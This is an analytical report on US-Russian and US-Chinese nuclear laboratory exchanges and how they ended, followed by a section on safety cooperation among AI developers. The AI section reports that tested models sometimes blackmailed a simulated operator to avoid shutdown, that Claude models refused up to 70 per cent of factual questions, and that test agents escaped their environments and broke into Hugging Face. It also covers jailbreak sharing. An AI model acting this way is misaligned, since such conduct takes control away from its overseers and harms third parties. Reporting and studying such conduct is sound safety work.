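Lindemuth had an interest in the matter, because he wanted the government to fund more work like his own, and he relied heavily on letters and meeting notes from his own files. His warning that American neglect might lead Russia to resume nuclear testing was speculative, since such a decision would depend on much more than the mood of weapons scientists. But Hagengruber of Sandia made much the same complaint about the effect of broken commitments.

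Lindemuth's criticism and the American case for strict access can both be right, because they address different questions. Energy Department managers asked whether Russia was allowing enough access in return for American money, while Lindemuth asked whether money was what the Russians most wanted in return. They badly needed it in the early 1990s, but as their finances recovered they had more reason to care about joint science and how the Americans treated them. By the early 2000s, Bunn writes, American managers were taking a "do it our way, since it's our money" approach, which made the cooperation less attractive to officials in Moscow just as they were beginning to need the money less.

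### Favours and concessions

Hecker writes in his epilogue that by the time of the Ukraine crisis in 2014, Washington was still willing to work on nuclear security but withheld approval for joint science and nuclear energy projects. Moscow wanted those projects but no longer wanted security cooperation that focused on its own sites. In Hecker's view, each government treated what the other wanted as a favour or concession, although both countries needed both kinds of work.

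Russia's recovery explains only part of this. Russia had less need for American fences once it could afford its own, but it still wanted joint science, which the United States refused. The two governments disagreed about which benefits were worth having. Hecker says that similar differences had already been weakening lab-to-lab cooperation for a decade. Anton Khlopkov, a Russian analyst writing for the Stanley Foundation, likewise concluded that the two countries had failed to create "mutually beneficial and equal cooperation". He wanted a new model that gave equal weight to both countries' priorities in nuclear energy and nuclear security.

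The two governments could in principle have traded one for the other, as the laboratories had in effect done in the early 1990s when they combined physics with security. But a government that regards cooperation as a favour to its rival can easily withdraw it as a punishment, and both governments did so in 2014 over Ukraine. That episode is limited evidence about reciprocity, because a conflict that serious might have ended even a balanced exchange.

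One of the few projects that survived was the two countries' work to return Russian-origin highly enriched uranium from third countries. This work did not require Americans to inspect Russian weapons sites, and Russia took part as a supplier recovering its own fuel rather than as a country in need of help. Those terms may explain why the work survived, but it was also much less sensitive than work inside the weapons complex, which may explain its survival just as well.

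Bunn proposes that any future cooperation should be between equals, with each country paying for its own part and contributing ideas. That would remove the main source of Russian resentment and much of the American case for audits. It would not have worked in 1994, when VNIIEF could not pay regular salaries and only the United States could pay for new alarms.

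## Government permission and the end of the exchanges

Even if Washington and Moscow had split every bill, as Bunn proposes, their scientists would still have needed government permission to work together. Government permission means both legal authority, which usually comes from a signed agreement or an official letter, and political backing, which means that someone senior will defend the contact when others attack it. One can exist without the other. In September 2013 the United States and Russia signed an agreement on joint nuclear research, but six months later neither government would let its weapons scientists meet.

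An exchange programme can lose government permission in several ways. Its term can run out without the parties renewing it, a government can cancel it when the work could have continued, or a country can stop needing what the other side provides. A better renewal clause might save a programme from lapsing through neglect, but it will not stop a government that wants to leave.

### The exchange with China

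The American laboratories hoped to repeat in China what they had started in Russia. Their main contact was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who was close to the Chinese weapons programme. In June 1990 five Americans visited the Lop Nur test site at his invitation. According to Hecker, the Chinese knew that only two of the five were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three were associated with American intelligence analysis.

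In February 1994 Yang brought senior people from the Chinese programme to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the visit to Lop Nur, but the US Energy Department refused. That May Yang advised Hecker by fax that he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads, if he came to China as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. "No mixing", Yang added. The academy's director could approve foreign visits himself, as long as no foreign officials took part.

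American laboratory directors had less freedom. Hecker wrote a white paper for Charles Curtis, the under-secretary of energy, and the three laboratories followed it with a joint proposal. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn of the State Department signed the letter that authorised scientific contacts. Hecker then took four colleagues to the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. Their hosts proposed work on subjects from lasers and shock waves to the protection of nuclear material, and were also interested in making weapons safer.

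The State Department approved contacts only on nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies and White House offices supervised them, because many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's links with the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Energy Department also brought in more of its laboratories, and China added civilian institutes. Los Alamos now had an official programme but had lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

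Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two countries held a week-long demonstration of an integrated MPC&A system in Beijing for Chinese officials and nuclear managers. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute, hosted it. Hecker and his colleagues hoped that success in the permitted subjects would eventually let them return to basic science and then to warhead safety.

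### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican congressman. Its original task was to find out whether China had acquired missile technology when two American companies, Loral and Hughes, launched satellites on Chinese rockets. Both companies later paid fines.

That October the committee extended its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese man had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead, and some information about other warheads. The Energy Department's head of counterintelligence, Notra Trulock, blamed espionage and poor security at the laboratories, and became one of the committee's main witnesses. In its classified report of January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information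 on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

The New York Times reported on 6 March that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors eventually charged Lee with moving restricted data to an insecure computer, but not with passing it to China. After months in solitary confinement, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. In September 2000 the newspaper admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

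Scholars at Stanford wrote that the Cox report had some important facts wrong and that several of its conclusions were unwarranted. The report did not make clear how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, was more careful than either the Cox report or the Stanford scholars. It found that China had obtained classified information through espionage, including basic designs of several modern warheads, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also advised the government to assess laboratory contacts separately, because they might help with safety and nonproliferation.

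The theft and the satellite launches had little to do with the exchange. The evidence about the W-88 reached the CIA two years before the first joint project, so the joint projects cannot have been the source. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, because Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since 1978. Hecker, who directed the laboratory for much of that time and has its reputation to defend, writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there.

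The exchange ended anyway. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power plants, kept working with its Chinese counterparts and sent a commissioner to China in 2001.

### Two words in a letter

By 2004 both sides wanted to resume the exchanges. Hu Side, a former director of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that this would take a letter from a senior American official to General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research. The letter had to state that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

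Linton Brooks, who ran the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, tried several times to get such a letter approved. Other officials in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial", because they still believed the Cox report. Brooks eventually told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it. Hu explained that Qian could not, because the Chinese media had spread the accusation widely and people who had once admired the country's bomb designers now suspected them of copying. Even some of the designers' relatives and friends seemed to believe it.

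The description "beneficial" seems accurate. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes American visits to nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the test tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. In return, the Americans offered knowledge of material accounting and arms control monitoring.

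Without the letter, the laboratories could work mainly with Chinese civilian institutes. They held another demonstration in Beijing in 2005 and helped to improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Olympics. The Chinese participants were told not to call this work "lab-to-lab". Hecker believes that the weapons sites benefited too, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned, but he admits that the Americans do not know how much the weapons sites adopted.

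### How WSSX lapsed

The warhead agreement with Russia, WSSX, ended much more quietly. Most accounts date its end to 2005, when it legally expired, though some give 2007. Under its 1994 terms, WSSX ran for five years at a time, and both governments had to approve each extension in writing after a joint review. It entered into force on 1 June 1995. Hathaway's *Executive Agreements Database* lists a protocol of 3 June 2000 that extended it, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline* records that it expired in June 2005 without a further extension.

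No term of the agreement ended in 2007, so the later date probably reflects how slowly the work stopped. In Hecker's round table, Jose Saloio of Sandia said that there were no new projects by 2006 and that the participants had ended the old ones by 2009. The two governments were still discussing a replacement agreement in 2008.

The decline had started before 2005. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF recalled that "the politicians" told his side in 2003 not to sign new contracts. Jerry Freedman, by then an Energy Department official, saw funding and the range of permitted topics shrink that same year. Russia wanted a more formal basis for scientific work than the Moscow Protocol of 1996, and both governments worried about who would be liable if something went wrong.

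Liability was also a problem in other agreements. The agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar programme made Russia responsible for nearly all accidents during American-funded work. A separate agreement on plutonium science did not, and the United States let it expire in July 2003. *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses*, in Nuclear Engineering International, attributes this to concern that American officials and contractors did not have enough protection. Arms Control Today reported that the State Department put projects under the expired agreement on hold. The Energy Department intended to continue existing projects in the closed cities.

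Under WSSX, each side had promised from the start not to sue over damage that resulted from using the other's information, and an annex dealt with intellectual property. Those terms suited an exchange of papers, but by 2000 Russian institutes were also doing a great deal of contract work, including costly experiments, and the promise did not clearly cover laboratory accidents.

The WSSX agreement had already expired when the United States proposed two more documents in 2006, one on liability and one on intellectual property. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF said that discussing legal technicalities took much time and effort while nobody had a legal basis for new contracts. Some Russians blame these demands for the end of WSSX, but the demands can explain only why the governments failed to revive the agreement. Many Americans blame the tightening of Russian security.

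WSSX became harder to defend as its purpose changed. Participants from Sandia remembered a large increase in money around 2000, after which laboratories that did not work on weapons joined. Robert Huelskamp said that the nonproliferation money went to the Russian laboratories and none to the American ones, and that the programme had lost the exchange that the "X" in its name stood for. On the Russian side, Vorontsova saw proposals for commercial technology and new jobs appear under an agreement about warhead safety. This worried Rosatom and, in her view, contributed to the decision not to renew the agreement.

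Russia was still interested in some joint work. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, wrote to his American counterpart proposing to drop the broader language that the two countries had added to WSSX and negotiate a separate agreement on basic and applied research. The countries did not sign one until 2013.

### Russia from 2012 to 2016

The Nunn-Lugar agreement was due to expire in June 2013. In 2012 Russia said publicly that the agreement's framework was "not consistent with our ideas" about how cooperation should work. Months of private talks followed. According to the Arms Control Association, managers delayed or halted many projects during the talks because they did not know whether the projects would have a legal basis.

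On 14 June 2013, three days before the agreement expired, the two governments moved the remaining projects under a 2003 multilateral agreement on cleaning up nuclear waste and other environmental hazards in Russia. The U.S. State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013) presented this as building on the success of Nunn-Lugar, but the new arrangement was much narrower. Arms Control Today reported that the US Energy Department could continue its security work with Rosatom, much of it planned to run until 2018, but that joint activities with the Russian defence ministry ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* also describes many Nunn-Lugar projects in Russia as winding down after the expiry.

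Russia thought it had outgrown the old agreement, but it had not yet turned against cooperation. That September, Kiriyenko and the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, signed the research agreement. It covered nuclear energy, nonproliferation, fusion and medical uses of radiation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Suspends Another Nuclear Agreement With the US* (2016).

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. In April the Energy Department told Rosatom it was suspending cooperation on nuclear energy. The Pulitzer Center reports that the department also slowed several joint projects in the first half of the year. Hecker notes in his epilogue that the mutual ban on meetings between weapons scientists extended to each other's conferences.

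Russia then ended most of the work on securing nuclear material. The ceremony outside Sarov took place on 16 December 2014, twenty years to the day after WSSX was signed. Each government could blame the other. On 22 January 2015, Rosatom said it was ready to resume cooperation when the American side was. Nikolai Ponomarev-Stepnoi, a former vice-president of the Kurchatov Institute, told the Pulitzer Center that both countries had made a special effort to publicise disagreements that would justify the break.

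The last cancellations came in the autumn of 2016, when the two countries were also quarrelling over Syria. On 3 October President Putin suspended an agreement on disposing of surplus weapons plutonium. The next day Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev signed an order suspending the 2013 research agreement. Russia also terminated an agreement on converting research reactors to run without highly enriched uranium. Hecker (2016), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts the research agreement as ended, though Medvedev's order formally only suspended it. Space Daily's *Russia suspends US joint nuclear energy research* quotes the Russian foreign ministry as saying that Moscow could "no longer trust Washington in such a sensitive sphere".

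Moscow justified this step partly by citing the Energy Department's April 2014 notice. The United States had therefore stopped part of the cooperation covered by the research agreement more than two years before Russia suspended the agreement. This supports Roth's view that the 2016 decisions had little practical effect.

### Why it ended

The conflict over Ukraine is the obvious explanation for what happened in 2014, and a comparison with China strengthens it. According to Hecker, the Russian weapons institutes also began working with the Chinese academy in the early 1990s, mainly on scientific subjects relevant to nuclear weapons. In June 2020 the academy's president sent medical supplies to the Russian nuclear cities with a letter about their long and continuing cooperation. The Russian institutes thus kept their Chinese partners after losing their American ones, which suggests that relations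 between governments mattered more than anything about the institutes themselves. The evidence is thin, because neither Russia nor China publishes much about this work.

But the conflict cannot explain the earlier endings. WSSX expired nine years before the annexation of Crimea, and Russia announced its objections to the Nunn-Lugar framework in 2012. Hostility after the annexation did not stop all nuclear cooperation either. In 2015, Russian and American officials worked closely on the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme.

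Russia's recovery and pride better explain the years from 2003 to 2013. In August 2010, when relations were fairly good, Medvedev signed a decree to leave the International Science and Technology Center, and its Moscow office closed in 2015. But Russia also proposed a research agreement in 2008 and signed one in 2013, so it did not simply want to be left alone. It was mainly rejecting assistance on American terms, for the reasons set out in the discussion of funding. National pride was also an obstacle in China, which had never depended on American money. General Qian wanted a sentence that cleared his scientists' names.

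Fear of espionage ended the exchange with China but did less damage to the one with Russia, although Russian security services steadily restricted access. One likely reason is that the Russian laboratories, unlike the Chinese ones, were the Americans' equals. China had conducted 45 or 46 nuclear tests, the United States 1,054 and the Soviet Union 715. Hecker acknowledges that China clearly had more to learn. That made it easy to see any contact as a chance to steal, even when the subject was locks and inventories.

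Disputes about liability and access slowed the work and used up good will, but governments could settle them when they cared enough. The United States and Russia completed talks on liability for their plutonium disposal programme in 2005, the year WSSX expired, and later signed a protocol. That programme had far more political support than a few workshops on warhead safety. NNSA's *U.S. and Russia Sign Liability Protocol* says the programme was meant to eliminate enough plutonium for 16,000 weapons.

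The retirement of the founders is the weakest explanation for the end of the exchanges. Supporters in government mattered, and the China exchange lost its best one when Curtis left the Energy Department in 1997. But many of the scientists were still available when permission ended. Hu Side wanted to resume work with Los Alamos in 2004, and Hecker, Avrorin and Ilkaev were planning their joint history in 2010. The lack of people to replace the founders is mainly a result of the break, because nobody has trained successors, and it will make a restart harder.

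The evidence suggests that the exchanges weakened for years before they ended. By 2014 Russia no longer needed the assistance, the warhead agreement had ended nine years earlier, and joint science had a new legal basis but no established programme. Few officials on either side had a strong reason to protect the remaining cooperation.

### Which endings were avoidable

WSSX was the easiest to save. Its founders could have arranged for it to continue unless one side objected, so that a government would have had to decide to end it and give a reason. They could also have settled liability for experiments at the outset, and put joint science in a separate agreement, as Kiriyenko later proposed, instead of stretching an agreement about warheads to cover it. None of this would have kept Russia in if it had firmly decided to leave, since either country could withdraw on six months' notice. But the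 participants' accounts of how WSSX ended describe drift and legal argument at least as much as a decision to end it.

Closer supervision would probably not have saved the exchange with China. It was already much more tightly controlled than the work with Russia, and that did not protect it once the accusations began. An agreed annual record of what each side had shown and learned might have helped more. Investigators could have checked it against the alleged thefts, and Brooks could have cited it when other officials refused to call the exchange beneficial. Congress might still not have listened in the spring of 1999, since the Jeremiah panel's findings made little difference.

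No clause in an agreement could have kept weapons scientists meeting normally after Russia annexed Crimea. But a separate agreement, run by a separate agency, might have preserved a few contacts on accidents and stolen material. Civilian nuclear regulators kept talking after the Cox report, and in 2013 a ten-year-old environmental agreement allowed projects to continue when their own legal basis was about to expire. Both cases worked because the governments already had a second channel when the main one failed.

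### Contacts that remain

After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he resumed contact with Chinese weapons specialists as a university researcher. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Hecker and Brandt, 2026) summarises the technical work from 2014 to 2020. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the Beijing institute that does theoretical work on warheads. China had severely restricted their foreign travel after 2013, so the meetings took place at Stanford's centre at Peking University. The participants worked through scenarios for nuclear terrorism, discussed how to trace the origin of nuclear material, and compared their assessments of North Korea's weapons. Both sides reported back to their governments.

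These meetings achieved some of what the laboratories had hoped for in 1994, but without access to each other's sites. In a 2020 review that Hecker cites, Brad Roberts of Livermore concluded that similar dialogues had helped each side understand the other's thinking but had not produced lasting changes in policy or reduced mistrust much.

Participants in one such dialogue met on 28 and 29 July 2026 at the nuclear security training centre outside Beijing that China and the United States opened together ten years earlier. They come from research centres and technical institutes in both countries and have met several times since 2018. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, hosted the meeting with a Chinese arms control association and the state centre that runs the site. NTI writes that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

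American laboratories are unlikely to get permission for more cooperation soon. Hecker sees little political support in the United States for working more closely with China. He also finds *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report accusing the Energy Department of failing to protect its research, alarmingly similar to the Cox report.

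## What AI developers exchange on safety today

Researchers at different American AI companies can talk to each other about safety without State Department approval, although competition law limits what the companies may agree on. So far, the companies have mostly exchanged information. Direct work between their technical staff, which was the core of lab-to-lab cooperation, is much rarer. The clearest example is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

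### Published findings

A company can publish a safety method without asking its rivals for anything in return. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when he and others founded the company, part of the plan was to publish technical advances in safety that other companies could adopt.

Amodei also describes how safety practices spread through hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice they consider responsible, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost always, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates mention it. Amodei has a stake in this account, since it helps justify building powerful models. If he is right, though, safety practices can spread between companies that never cooperate, because they want to hire the same people.

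Developers also publish jointly through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Publications* lists guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists pay for outside research through a $12 million AI Safety Fund. One grant helped fund a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams at any company can use the test.

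Publication works best for ideas that a competent engineer can apply after reading about them, like the coded locks of the 1960s, and badly for findings that would also help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a proposal to sort the results of biological safety tests into those a company publishes, those it shares with trusted experts and those it keeps to itself. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF described almost the same three categories under WSSX.

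### Threat reports through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit funded by its members' fees and does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The United States spent far more on securing Russian nuclear material, but physical security such as fencing costs more than meetings, and most AI safety work takes place inside the companies and does not appear in the Forum's accounts. The Forum's board has one executive from each member, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. By contrast, the laboratory directors themselves started the nuclear exchanges.

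In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information that they would normally keep confidential. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records that the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year on the agreement's scope and legal protections. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. It also covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, and signs that a model has a capability that could cause great harm, for example in making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

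The members also agreed on what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. If one company sends another a collection of jailbreaks, for example, the second company may use them to test its own model and train it to resist such attacks, but not to make the model a better product in general. This restriction is meant to prevent capability spillover, in which shared safety knowledge helps the recipient build a more capable model. However, the sender has no obvious way to check that the recipient complies, because the relevant work happens inside the recipient's own training process.

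In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used this material to write guidance on requests that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might make. Three months later, it said that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no examples or figures, so outsiders cannot check this claim or tell how much each member contributes, or whether all of them do.

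The agreement is weaker on accidents. Its categories do not expressly include a company's own failures, such as a test that went wrong, although a member could probably report one as a sign of a dangerous capability. The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing between companies from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a government body, often because the law requires it. It argues that near misses should mainly be shared voluntarily, and that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties. Its members would have to file the incident reports, so they gain from a narrow definition of an incident. But the Forum may be right that people are more open in voluntary exchanges, since the Russian specialist who asked Paul White in 1993 what to do when people stop obeying the rules is unlikely to have asked a regulator.

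The companies seem to have found it easier to cooperate against outsiders. American companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The Forum published a brief on distillation in February 2026. A commercial blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April that they were using the Forum to share methods of detecting it. Sharing these methods protects the companies' businesses at least as much as the public. WSSX had a similar element, since both governments wanted to keep warhead designs from third countries.

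### Two companies test each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results at the same time in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on the market, but each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models because filters that block dangerous requests would have interfered with the tests.

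The companies looked for signs of misalignment, meaning unintended aims or unwanted behavior in a model. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the companies used simulated scenarios to study how models handle requests for harmful help, and whether they flatter users who are wrong, sabotage work or try to protect themselves. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic also reported that every model it studied, including its own, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to keep itself running.

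OpenAI's own tests also measured whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, how it responds to jailbreaks, how often it makes up facts, and whether it deceives people to reach a goal. In the tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused much less often but got more answers wrong. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models fairly resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

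These results do not reliably rank the models. Each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew them far better than its rival's, and OpenAI warned against treating the figures as an exact comparison. A model may also behave differently in an invented scenario than in real use. The results were already out of date when they appeared, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then.

The exercise is better evidence about the companies than about the models. Anthropic published, at some commercial cost, a finding that a competitor's model had done best in Anthropic's own tests. Each company also had to trust the other with lowered safeguards, though only for a limited time and on products that anyone could buy. Each learned which weaknesses the other had thought to look for.

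Commercial disputes can threaten such access. In early August that summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was normal in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, so the two companies kept safety work separate from the dispute.

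There is no public sign that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeated their joint exercise. Trust between the US and Russian weapons laboratories grew through repeated joint work, and a single round cannot show whether the two companies would build trust in the same way.

### A nuclear classifier

One AI safety project involved the American weapons laboratories. Anthropic worked with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and with the department's laboratories to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In August 2025 they announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless ones, such as a student's question about how a reactor works, and worrying ones, such as a request for help with a weapon.

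The government specialists supplied indicators of a dangerous conversation, and Anthropic used them to build the classifier. Anthropic reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests, which used artificial rather than real customer conversations. This division of labour resembles negative guidance. The specialists could identify alarming questions without explaining how a warhead works, although a list of such questions still reveals some information.

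Anthropic offered to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards. The Forum's annual report for 2024 and 2025 lists four workstreams, on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and frameworks for managing risk. By 2026 the Forum had added a fifth, on nuclear threats. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a plan to work with outside specialists in nuclear security and disarmament to develop common views of the threats and of ways to test for them. The Forum will publish material only after experts have reviewed it, because a paper on how AI could help someone build a bomb might itself help them build it.

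Whether other members now use the classifier is not public. If they do, Anthropic will have given them the product of a long collaboration that they took no part in. They could install a similar filter, but deciding what to do with borderline conversations takes tacit knowledge.

### Contact between staff

Technical staff from different companies meet in the Forum's biology workstream, where specialists from its members and from outside discuss threats, tests and safeguards. The Forum also alerted researchers doing similar work at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

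The developers' most substantial recent product is a shared method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Until now, two companies could disagree about whether the same jailbreak was urgent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* says that security experts from the member companies wrote the framework. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A jailbreak that yields material of little practical use would therefore score lower than one that reliably unlocks serious attacks and that a beginner could find.

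The Forum is still testing whether different raters give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Without a common measure, developers can tell each other that they have found something serious, but not how serious it is. Soviet and American physicists had to make a comparable check before the 1988 experiment, to see whether their models of the rock agreed.

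Younger's team worked on site in Sarov, but none of these arrangements has one developer's researchers working on another's premises. The joint evaluation came closest, though the two teams mostly tested models separately and shared their findings.

### The July incident and the calls to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency and said the FBI had declined to comment. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other companies' systems from environments that were supposed to be secure.

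ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that other AI companies then disclosed worrying events of their own. One company's admission may have made it easier for the next to speak up. But the companies made these statements publicly, under pressure from journalists and members of Congress. The statements do not show that the companies had been warning each other in private. Public statements also usually give less detail than an engineer at a rival firm needs.

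The Hugging Face incident helped change Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and the incident had shown agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

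The essay links its central phrase to a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He does not propose to stop training models. His plan begins with evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He says some of these would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states.

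In November Amodei also proposed legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how far AI may improve itself without human control. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay may give safety researchers more time, but it does not transfer knowledge to another company. Neither essay commits Anthropic to a second round of tests with OpenAI.

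By then, competing developers were talking to each other, though mostly about rules. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the discussions had started before Amodei's first essay.

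### Evaluators and auditors

Amodei's plan would give the evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" to a company. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, as one candidate, and compares the role to that of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to this in September without waiting for others, and had begun working with such evaluators by the time of the November essay.

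This access is deeper than what OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. An evaluator who sees how a model is trained can notice problems that never show up in tests of the finished product. But the evaluator's job is to check the company, as a treaty inspector checks a country. Rival developers do not automatically learn what the evaluator learns, and a company would probably grant less access if they did.

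The US government has encouraged similar steps. On 29 September President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its four voluntary commitments focus on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation.

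The accord set no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the published deadlines requires a company to share its auditor's findings with another.

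### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies intended to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had originally wanted the government involved, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

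The plan covers pre-release tests, rules for reporting safety incidents and the certification of auditors. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, adds that the founders had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Membership was also undecided. The first assessments were not expected to include Meta or the many developers who release their models for anyone to download, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would shut such competitors out. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

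The companies have not said publicly who will fund the authority. FINRA is funded largely by fees from the firms it oversees, so members' fees are a reasonable guess. By early December, no launch had been reported, and the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined.

If the authority starts work, it could make incident reports from different companies easier to compare. That would help engineers learn from each other's accidents, provided the reports reach them and not only the authority's staff. People from three competing companies have at least been meeting for several months to plan the authority, though it is not known how many of them are safety researchers.

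### The arrangements compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Contact" means direct contact between technical staff at different developers, unless otherwise noted.

| Arrangement | Contact | Reciprocity | Funding | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
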